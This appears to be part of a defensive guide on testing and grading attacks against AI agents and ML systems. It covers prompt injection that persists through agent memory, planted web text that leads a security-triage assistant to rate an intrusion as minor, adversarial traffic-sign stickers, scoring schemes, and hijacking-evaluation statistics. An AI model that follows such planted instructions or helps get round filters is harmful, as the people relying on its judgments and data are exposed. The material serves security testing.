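Counting by session can also miss attacks that span sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes attacks in which untrusted content enters memory in one interaction and influences a tool call in a later one. For example, an agent could save a note from a hostile web page on Monday, then work on internal systems on Tuesday with no other outside input. The rule covers this case only if the developer counts the saved note as untrustworthy input on Tuesday.

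Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Requiring a person's approval therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't remove the attacker's reach. Meta also says the rule doesn't address results of prompt injection that the company considers less serious, such as misinformation in an agent's reply.

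That exclusion matters for the assistant that triages security alerts. It reads attackers' text, sees sensitive incident data and updates tickets, so it has all three properties and needs supervision. A person approves its destructive actions, but rating an incident as minor isn't destructive. If the owner removes C by limiting the assistant to writing summaries for analysts, the assistant satisfies the rule. But a misleading summary could still lead an analyst to dismiss a serious incident, which is the outcome the owner most wants to prevent. So an owner can't refute a penetration claim just by showing that the system follows the Rule of Two.

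### Questions to ask about a claimed constraint

**Is the constraint enforced outside the model?** If a system prompt tells the model never to forward private mail, planted text may lead the model to ignore that instruction. A mail server that blocks unapproved recipients works regardless of what the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues judge such controls by the reference monitor, an old standard from computer security. A reference monitor must check every relevant action, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify.

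Enforcement outside the model can reduce how many tasks an agent completes, and it doesn't stop every attack. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system that tracks where data came from and restricts what an agent may do with it. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. But systems like this usually trust whatever the user types, including hostile text that an attacker gets the user to paste in.

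**Is the constraint enabled in production?** The security company Sophos notes that sandboxing is optional in some agent products, including OpenClaw. Product documentation can show that a sandbox is available, but confirming that the deployment uses it requires checking the live configuration.

An attacker may be able to influence a constraint without an administrator's account. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, uses a language model to write and update those rules, and the Progent paper tests attacks on that model. A list of approved websites has a similar weakness if one of the sites lets anyone post.

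A new connector or a changed setting may remove a constraint that defeats an attack path. For example, most outsiders can't reach an agent that works only with internal documents, but they can once someone connects it to a mailbox. Microsoft advises organizations to approve the publishers of connectors, turn off the setting that allows all of a connector's tools, and enable only the tools an agent needs. If employees can change the setting a constraint depends on, the tester should report the path as closed only under the current configuration. The same applies to signing and pinning model files, which protect a deployer only while the loading software enforces them.

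### Traffic signs and cars with a memory

Sometimes the constraint that defeats an attack is a design feature added for reasons other than security. Researchers have made stickers that hide a traffic sign from a recognition model, and posters that make a model see a sign that isn't there. They tested most of these attacks on academic models, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests such attacks on commercial cars.

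The study, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, used four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The researchers reproduced three sticker attacks that earlier papers had shown could work on models other than those used to design them. They developed each attack on two public models, because an attacker wouldn't have access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25 mph speed limit signs (one recognized both), which gave five pairings of car and sign. The three attacks and two public models brought the total to 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times.

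Every car recognized the unaltered signs every time. The stickers failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked in all three runs of each of the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to a different model. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, so the attack can work on that car, but stickers can't generally hide signs from commercial cars.

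One likely reason for the low rate is that some cars remember a sign they have detected until they pass it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

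Suppose the approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds in any one period with probability *p*. If the periods are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are:

P(hide a real sign) = *p*ᵐ

P(show a fake sign) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* = 50% and five periods, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the fake sign about 97%. Averaging results over the individual periods would give 50% for both.

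Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to measurements of the three hiding attacks on the academic models they were designed to attack. Allowing for memory lowered the estimated success rates from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 47.5% to 5.2%, and from 87.1% to 45.1%. On other academic models, the most successful of the three had estimated rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for showing a fake one. The tests on real cars covered only hiding, so the prediction that fake signs would work better has not been tested on the road.

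Memory of stop signs doesn't explain all the results. The car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled has it. Commercial recognition models may differ too much from the public models on which the researchers developed the stickers.

The test conditions also limit what the failures prove. The researchers drove at 5 mph on a rooftop parking structure on sunny afternoons. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 meters at that speed, but only about 2 seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gave the cars more chances to detect and remember the sign, so hiding attacks might do better in normal traffic. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign, but a human driver might still see the sign and stop.

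### One finding in five production systems

Testers often work on a copy of the system to avoid disrupting the real one. The copy may run a different model version, start with an empty memory, lack a filter, or use simulated tools that accept every request. It may also pass web pages to the model in a different format, which can change how often the model follows instructions planted in them. Each difference can make a finding look more or less serious than it is on the real system.

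In a hypothetical test of the security assistant, an intruder's web page contains text that describes related alerts as false positives. Without the text, the assistant escalates the alert in all 100 runs. With the text, it rates the incident as minor in 12 of 100 runs, and no analyst looks at it. The table shows how five possible differences between the test copy and the production system would affect this finding.

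| Difference in production | Chance that the intrusion stays hidden | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The web lookup returns only a numerical reputation score | 0 by this path | Disappears |
| An analyst has to approve closing a ticket, but not a low rating | 12% | Survives unchanged |
| A filter removes three in four planted pages | 3% | Survives but is less likely |
| The intrusion sets off three alerts, which the assistant rates separately | 0.2% to 12% | Survives but is probably less likely |
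| The assistant saves its conclusion about the website and reuses it | 12% at first, higher for later alerts | Worsens |

The lookup returns a reputation score instead of the page's text, so the attacker can't use the page to get text to the model. This path would reopen if the lookup also returned a description written by the website's owner. The score doesn't block other paths, and the intruder may still be able to put text in a filename. Requiring an analyst's approval to close a ticket doesn't stop the attack, because the attack doesn't involve closing one.

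The filter's 3% rate is based on the assumption that it catches effective texts as often as ineffective ones. If an intruder could test texts against the filter first, the rate would be closer to 12%.

The intruder has to hide all three alerts from the assistant. If the assistant has a 12% chance of missing each alert and the results are independent, the chance that it misses all three is 0.12³, or about 0.2%. If whatever misleads it once misleads it every time, the chance stays at 12%. The tester can measure the actual rate by running the three alerts together and counting how often the assistant misses all of them.

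In the last case, one successful attack can hide later alerts about the same website, because the assistant's memory then contains a note that the site is harmless. The test couldn't have revealed this, since every run began with an empty memory.

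## How do testers grade how hard an attack is?

Testers grade their findings so that owners know whether a confirmed attack path is open to anyone with an email account or would take a specialist half a year to use. The common scales measure different things. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) describes what an attacker needs to exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. The attack-potential method, which the car industry adopted from product certification, adds up the effort an attack takes. MITRE's ATLAS catalog records how much evidence there is that a technique works, and Microsoft grades flaws in its AI products mainly by their consequences.

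### What CVSS treats as difficult

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS, 2023) uses five metrics to describe how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw. Its owner, FIRST, is a US nonprofit that supports the teams who respond to computer security incidents.

| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent (such as the same local network), local, or physical |
| Attack complexity | Low, or high if the attacker has to get around a security mechanism or obtain a secret specific to the target |
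| Attack requirements | None, or present if success depends on conditions in the deployment that the attacker doesn't fully control |
| Privileges required | None, low (an ordinary user's), or high (an administrator's) |
| User interaction | None, passive (the victim does something ordinary, such as viewing a page), or active (the victim takes a deliberate step, such as dismissing a warning) |

Other metrics describe the damage, and a formula combines all the metrics into a score from 0 to 10. To build the formula, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of values into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups' severity. Because the score mixes ease with damage, a difficult attack with terrible consequences can outscore an easy one that does little harm. The five values are therefore a better guide than the score to how hard an attack is.

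Vendors usually publish only a base score, which leaves out much of what decides whether a path is feasible. FIRST tells assessors to assume the attacker knows the target well and the system has whatever configuration the attack needs. The score doesn't reflect how the attacker got any necessary credentials, and the complexity rating doesn't depend on how much time or how many attempts the attack takes.

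Owners can adjust a score to reflect some of the details of their own system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst cases that apply to no particular system, and strongly recommends adding environmental and threat metrics. Environmental metrics replace the base values with ones that fit the deployment, so an owner can change the attack vector from network to adjacent for a machine with no internet connection. The threat metric records whether anyone has published or used an exploit. The CVE Program, which maintains a public catalog of software flaws, recommends that its records also state the exposure, authentication and configuration that an attack depends on.

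Scores for the same attack can differ, as they do for EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists it at 9.3 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE 2025 32711* lists it at 7.5 (high). Both listings use CVSS version 3.1 and give the same values for difficulty: network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. They differ only in how they rate the damage. The 9.3 score is based on the assumption that the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and lets the attacker alter some data as well as read it.

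The values they agree on are also debatable. Under version 4.0, the victim's question to Copilot might count as passive interaction, and an assessor could reasonably rate getting past Copilot's three defenses as high complexity.

CVSS distinguishes only coarsely between prompt injections. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gave eight of them scores from 5.9 to 9.3. All eight had the same attack vector and required no privileges. They differed only in complexity and user interaction, with just three combinations of those values among them.

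### Adding up the attacker's effort

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes a method for measuring effort that derives from the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. According to *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014), the Common Criteria define attack potential as the effort an attack takes, expressed in terms of the attacker's expertise, resources and motivation. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) list the points that the vehicle standard suggests.

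| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a month 4, up to six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

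An attack's feasibility is high if its total is 13 or less, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. Motivation is part of the definition but isn't one of the factors, so the total estimates how hard an attack is to carry out, not whether anyone wants to do it.

Little in the table is specific to cars, so testers can use it for AI systems. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on camera-based driving systems, derives the knowledge score from whether each attack assumed white-box, gray-box or black-box access. That makes sense if the deployer keeps the weights secret. If the deployed model is public, anyone can have white-box access to it, and the knowledge score should be zero.

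What an attacker needs to know about a system can change the feasibility rating a great deal. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated an attacker who falsifies the position reports that a lane-keeping system relies on. Earlier attacks of this kind needed confidential design data to avoid detection. This attacker instead learned what normal reports look like from recorded traffic on the car's internal network. The attack pushed the car 1.25 meters sideways, more than the 0.9 meters needed to leave the lane, and did about as well as one that used the design data. It also scored 13 points lower for difficulty, which raised its feasibility from low to high. Both attackers start between the sensor and the steering controller, so the high rating applies to someone who has already gotten into the car's network.

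Breier and Hou found that the total depends heavily on assumptions unrelated to the product. They scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The same attack received each of the four ratings, depending on who was attacking and whether another researcher had already published the method. An owner can work on their own car for as long as they like, while a thief has to remove a part and put it back unnoticed. This difference alone accounts for 10 points. Breier and Hou also cite industry criticism that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently.

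### What "feasible" means in ATLAS

In September 2025, MITRE added a maturity level to each technique in ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These levels grade the evidence for an attack rather than its difficulty. A very hard attack can be rated "realized" because one well-funded group carried it out, and an easy one can stay at "feasible" because nobody has tried it.

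"Feasible" is the lowest of the three levels in ATLAS, and one success in a laboratory is enough to qualify. A penetration tester who calls an attack feasible is making a much stronger claim, about a particular attacker and deployment. For instance, the prompt injections that Hofer and colleagues tuned on small open models worked on those models but almost never on GPT-5. The ATLAS level is therefore not proof that an attack is feasible in the tester's sense.

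Even a "realized" rating doesn't show that an attack is feasible against a particular company. Attackers have distributed malicious model files, but a company that only sends requests to a commercial model doesn't load such files. A technique's level also can't fall when developers fix the weakness, because the level depends on whether somebody has ever used the technique.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026) announced a filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity to help them prioritize. A tester with a week might reasonably start with techniques that attackers have already used, then check whether the deployment is exposed to them.

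### How vendors grade reports

Microsoft's published severity classification for its AI systems rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the user. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft says it also considers how easy an attack is to carry out, but user interaction is the only aspect of difficulty included in the definitions of these two ratings.

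The rules for paying researchers are narrower. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker, attempts to extract the system prompt, and flaws that depend on extensive or unlikely actions by the user. Researchers must reproduce the flaw on the latest version of the product. Awards go up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's responses and $30,000 for getting a product to run the attacker's code.

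The exclusion is a sensible way to avoid paying for the many chats in which someone only gets Copilot to be rude to them. But it doesn't work as a general test for penetration, because a customer who talks a refund chatbot into an undeserved payment harms the company and no other user. The assistant that triages security alerts also fits the severity classification badly. If planted text makes it rate a serious incident as minor, the security team would miss an intrusion, even though nobody's data has leaked and it is unclear whether a low rating counts as a privileged action.

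Microsoft's classification also has no category for altering a model's weights. The bounty program removed "model manipulation" from its awards in September 2025 to match the classification. A researcher who broke into a model repository would presumably report an ordinary failure of access control. That would be a fair description of the flaw, but it would leave out what the attacker could make the AI system do.

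GitLab, which makes a software development platform, publishes prompt injection flaws as defects in particular versions of its product. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists one from October 2026 that affected three series of releases until GitLab fixed them. Customers who run the software themselves can check whether their version is affected. Copilot's users couldn't do this with EchoLeak because Microsoft runs the service and fixed the flaw for everyone at once. For a hosted product, a tester has to repeat the attack to learn whether it still works.

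### Two paths, two scales

Suppose an outsider with a chatbot account wants to alter the model's weights. Suppose another outsider wants to steal a company's correspondence by emailing instructions to an AI assistant that summarizes an employee's inbox on request and can send mail without approval.

CVSS can't score the attempt on the weights if the testers have found no way to reach them, because it grades vulnerabilities and there isn't one. To get a score, suppose the chatbot leaks an administrator's password for the model repository from an internal document, as imagined earlier, and the deployer loads new files from there automatically. The tester might choose these values:

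| CVSS 4.0 metric | Altering the weights with the password | Emailing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None | Present |
| Privileges required | High | None |
| User interaction | None | Passive |

The email attack has requirements because the attacker can't control whether the model follows the text on a given occasion. Oddly, sending an email looks no easier on these metrics than using an administrator's password to replace a company's model. Before computing a score, FIRST sorts each combination of attack vector, privileges and interaction into one of three levels, and both attacks fall in the middle one. FIRST also groups attacks by complexity and requirements, which puts the email attack in the less severe of two levels.

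The comparison also depends on which component the tester considers vulnerable. If it is the repository, the attacker needs high privileges. If it is the chatbot that reveals the password, the attacker needs only an account, which FIRST doesn't count as a privilege when attackers can create one themselves, and the altered weights count as damage to another system. Both descriptions are defensible, but they produce different scores for the same sequence of actions.

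Testers can use the attack-potential method to give a rating even when nobody has found a way into the system. The points below are illustrative judgments, and another tester might assign different ones.

| Factor | Weights, no known way in | Weights, with the password | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 1 | 0 |
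| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 (very low) | 8 (high) | 4 (high) |

The method rates the email attack as much more feasible than an unaided attempt on the weights, which seems right. The leaked password makes the attacker's job much easier, cutting the total from 40 to 8. A CVSS score doesn't reflect this difference if the tester scores only the tampering with the repository, because that score assumes the attacker already has the credential.

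If an ordinary account gives no route to the repository, testers should state in the finding that the path is closed. An owner who sees only a rating of "very low" may think testers measured a small but real chance that the attack would work.

The gaps in points between time bands can also outweigh the other factors. Suppose the email attack takes an expert a month and requires restricted information about the assistant's tools. The total is 4 + 6 + 3 = 13, and feasibility is still high. If the expert needs five weeks, the total is 17 + 6 + 3 = 26 and feasibility falls to very low, though the attack is only slightly harder. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months, which would make the five-week attack's feasibility medium.

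### Success that varies, alarms that ring

Both scales developed around flaws that work almost every time once the attacker meets the conditions, but prompt injection is often less reliable. In the earlier invented example, planted text succeeded once in 10,000 runs through web pages and once in 250 by email. CVSS would give both attacks the same value for attack requirements, although the email attack is 40 times as likely to succeed. It would also give that value to an attack that works half the time.

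The attack-potential method can account for repeated attempts only through elapsed time. If one email in 250 succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 750 emails for a 95% chance of at least one success. Sending them all in a day scores 0 for time, while sending ten a day takes 75 days and scores 17. With 3 points added for expertise, the one-day attack totals 3, which rates as high feasibility, and the 75-day attack totals 20, which rates as low.

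Neither total includes the chance that a defender spots the attack. In practice the patient attacker may do better, because a sudden flood of emails is easy to notice. ud din and Ahmed describe an attack that set off alarms at most 2.4% of the time across seven monitoring systems, versus 66% to 100% for conventional attacks in the reported comparisons. The standard risk calculation still gave their attack and four conventional ones the same maximum risk value. They propose adjusting the risk by the measured detection rate. This adjustment would also suit AI systems, as long as testers measure detection with the deployed monitors.

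Attacks through sensors fit CVSS poorly for a different reason. A note left in front of a robot's camera doesn't travel over a network, and it isn't a physical attack by FIRST's definition because the attacker never touches the robot. The choice of attack vector matters because one of the vehicle standard's simpler methods rates feasibility by vector alone, with every network attack rated high and every physical attack very low.

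OWASP, a software security organization, has been developing a scale for AI. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes a March 2026 version that extends CVSS with factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. These two factors would distinguish an assistant that can send mail from one that can only write summaries. They mainly concern how much damage a manipulated agent can do, so a tester would still need to report how often the manipulation works. According to Breier and Hou, Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort for machine-learning models in automated driving.

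### How long a grade lasts

Breier and Hou point out that the first person to attack a chip may need weeks or months to discover how, while anyone repeating the attack needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. Smart-card evaluators therefore grade discovering an attack separately from repeating it. The same split would help with prompt injection, where an expert may spend a month finding a text that works, after which anybody can paste it into an email.

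A grade can also come to overstate how easy an attack is. Once a provider fixes a flaw or retrains its model, the published text may stop working, so the next attacker would have to start over. A grade therefore needs a date and the version of the system the testers attacked.

AI tools now shorten the discovery as well. Hofer and colleagues found that a stronger model wrote much more effective injections than a weaker one, and an AI agent apparently built the malicious model that JFrog discovered in November 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using automated hacking frameworks that security testers had built for their own work, and ran them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal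 resellers.

The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster than people working without them, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. It also said that they exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. The frameworks mainly change how much an attack costs. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

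This happened quickly enough to make a grade out of date within weeks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of November 3, experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described a rise that had begun in September. A tester who marked a path down in October because nobody seemed to be using such attacks would have missed attacks that were already happening but had not yet been reported.

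The CVSS threat metric may be too coarse to reflect how AI changes the difficulty of an attack. It takes its highest value if attackers have targeted a flaw or if someone has made a tool that simplifies exploiting it. If a general-purpose AI framework counts as such a tool, almost every known flaw gets the highest value and the metric no longer distinguishes between them. If only tools for the specific flaw count, the metric understates what an unskilled attacker with a good model can do.

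### Skill is for sale, access is not

In the attack-potential table, AI mainly reduces the points for time and expertise. The email attack's rating barely changes, even though more people can now carry it out, because its feasibility already had the highest rating.

AI tools can greatly change the rating of the attempt on the weights. If they remove the need for expertise and cut the time to a month, the total falls from 40 to 21 and feasibility rises from very low to low. If they cut the time to a week, the total is 18 and feasibility is medium. In both cases, the testers still haven't found a way into the repository. The method adds up factors that don't substitute for one another. A difficult window of opportunity adds only 10 points, so an attack that is easy in every other respect gets a high feasibility rating even if the attacker almost never has the opportunity. Similarly, an attacker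 either has write access to the repository or doesn't, and skill can't replace that access, however easy the skill is to get.

Skill can help an attacker find access, though. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they usually got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The access already existed in these cases, and the models made it easy to find. The NCSC warned in November that an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. For the chatbot in the example, a tester should therefore no longer give the owner much credit for the password being buried in an obscure document.

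AI can also find a way in when nobody has carelessly left one open. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking range, or practice network, that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, although it contained no planted flaw. On December 1, the NCSC called this a significant step up and advised organizations to expose less to the internet. The result doesn't prove that an outsider can reach a given model repository, because a practice network is not a particular company's network. But it weakens any claim that a path is closed just because it would take a rare expert to get in.

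Controls hold up best when they don't depend on the attacker's skill. A list of approved recipients, for example, works however well the attacker writes. The NCSC says that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that current frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones may not be. Testers should start by revisiting grades that rely on a filter, because an attacker who writes well may get past it.

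## What evidence shows that a path is real?

A grade is only useful if the attack path behind it works. To show that it does, testers need a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat the attack and check every step. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose nine items as the minimum record for each finding. The table lists each item with a problem it helps prevent.

| Item | What the tester records | Problem if it is missing |
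|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's role, access and limits | Readers may mistake an administrator's attack for an outsider's |
| Operational objective | The outcome the system has to preserve | Nobody can tell a violation from an odd answer |
| Influence surface | Where the attacker's material entered | The owner doesn't know which input to protect |
| Scenario | The attacker's actions, in order | The path may contain a step the attacker can't take |
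| Induced behavior | What the AI system did | The harm may have come from another program or a person |
| Objective violation | How that behavior defeated the objective | A later check may have made the behavior harmless |
| Reproducibility | Number of runs, success rate and configuration | A fluke may look like a reliable attack, and the owner can't confirm a fix |
| Operational impact | How serious the consequences are | The owner can't decide what to fix first |
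| Remediation | Which controls would break the path | The owner may retrain a model when removing one permission would do |

If people act on the system's output, Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want the report to document how the output influenced them. If the system uses tools, they want the report to record its permissions, its tool calls and the effects of those calls. They reject findings such as "the model was fooled" as too vague.

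### The run without the attack

The nine items don't include a run without the attack, although Allahbakhsh and colleagues use one in their example to check that the security assistant normally escalates the alert. The record should list this run as a separate item.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, pair every attack with a control run that has the same task and permissions but a harmless document in place of the malicious one. They subtract one failure rate from the other and call the difference the attack's advantage:

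advantage = failure rate with the attack − failure rate with the control

A harmless document is a better control than no document. The security assistant may rate an alert differently if it finds no web page for the suspicious domain than if it finds an ordinary software-update notice. A control without a page would therefore not separate the effect of the planted instruction from the effect of finding a page.

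In the hypothetical test described earlier, the assistant missed the intrusion in 12 of 100 runs with the planted text and in none of the 100 runs without it. If the text had no effect and the 12 failures fell at random among the 200 runs, the chance that all of them would fall in the runs with the text is about 1 in 5,800. One failure in 20 runs with the text and none in 20 without it would be almost no evidence that the text had an effect, because a single random failure is equally likely to fall in either group.

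### The configuration that actually ran

For each run, Allahbakhsh and colleagues record the versions of the model and system prompt, the settings that control randomness, the documents the system retrieved, its tool permissions and calls, its output, and the final state of the ticket. Testers should take these details from the run's logs rather than the test plan, because the run can differ from the plan.

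Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September report on the model's abilities and risks, describes such a case. Gray Swan had labeled some runs for earlier system cards "without thinking", meaning the model answered without reasoning at length first. But the model was reasoning in those runs, because a new default turned thinking on unless the tester explicitly set it.

The model named in a test result may not be the one that answered. Anthropic's safeguards redirect some requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one coding test, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had produced 95% of the valid responses. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A tester of the deployed product should count the older model's failures, since customers get the same fallback, but the 9.26% rate does not measure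 Fable 5.1's own resistance.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in its Claude Cowork product. With the safeguards off, 2.64% of attack attempts succeeded, but customers can't run the product that way because it always checks for planted instructions. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The 31.5% figure therefore doesn't apply to a company that has the safeguards on.

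### Tracing the attack from start to finish

The record also has to connect the attacker's action to the violated objective. For the security assistant, the logs should show that it fetched the page, that the planted text reached the model, that the model then gave the incident a low rating, and that no analyst looked at it in time. If any of these links is missing, the tester has shown that the action and the violation happened in the same run, but not that the action caused the violation.

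Before the model answers, Alpay and Alpay check whether the forbidden material is still in its input. This check helps explain an attack's success rate, because two systems could both fail in 5% of runs for different reasons. In one, a filter stops 90% of planted texts and the model follows half of those that get through. In the other, every text reaches the model, which follows 5% of them. An attacker who finds a wording that always passes the filter could succeed about half the time against the first system, but would still succeed only 5% of the time against the second.

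### What repeated attempts add

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 200, by the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ given earlier. A tester who reports the 63% assumes that the attacker gets 200 attempts and that a failed attempt reveals nothing about the next, and both assumptions are often wrong.

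Repeated attempts against the same target are seldom independent, because they share the model, its instructions and often the attacker's text. An attacker may also get only one attempt. When the security assistant escalates an alert, an analyst starts investigating and may lock the intruder out within the hour, so the relevant rate for that intruder is 0.5%.

A run of failures is also easy to overinterpret. If an attack fails in all 60 trials, the highest success rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that solves:

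(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05

The upper bound is about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, so it takes about 600 trials without a success to lower the bound to 0.5%.

This calculation also assumes independent trials. If the 1,100 failed attempts against Claude Cowork were independent, they would give an upper bound of about 0.3%, but Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 test environments. If attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, it is safer to count environments, and no successes in 110 gives an upper bound of about 2.7%. Neither bound covers attacks that the testers didn't try. Alpay and Alpay point out that an observed violation proves the tested system insecure in that respect, but that finding none doesn't prove it secure.

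### What government testers found in January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much repeated attempts and new attacks could change the results of agent hijacking tests. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo and an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

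The testers planted instructions for five tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most serious was stealing and deleting a user's files and then demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others.

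The average also hid large differences between tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious script but seldom carried out the data theft. A tester should therefore report the rate for the action that violates the objective. An average that includes harmless emails could make the ransom attack look much easier than it is.

In another test, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The testers developed the new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the banking, travel and team chat settings, which suggests that an attacker might not need detailed knowledge of the target's environment.

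The model is now old, so the percentages don't describe current systems. But a tester who had used only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger.

### Current rates by number of attempts

The September 2026 system card gives success rates for one, ten and fifteen attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark from 1,804 attacks that people wrote in its competitions and that worked on many models.

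| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Claude's rates are low partly because nobody adapted the attacks to the models in the table. Anthropic excluded models that participants had attacked in the competitions, since the attacks tend to work better on those models.

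Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which trained on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. The last column of the next table shows how many scenarios would have had at least one success if every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding. All the tests ran without the detectors for planted instructions.

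| Model and setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

In every row, the successful attacks were concentrated in fewer scenarios than we would expect if attempts succeeded independently. All five successful attacks on Opus 5 while it operated a computer occurred in the same scenario. The 0.18% average therefore understates a serious problem for the owner of a system like that one, and may overstate the risk to systems like the other 13.

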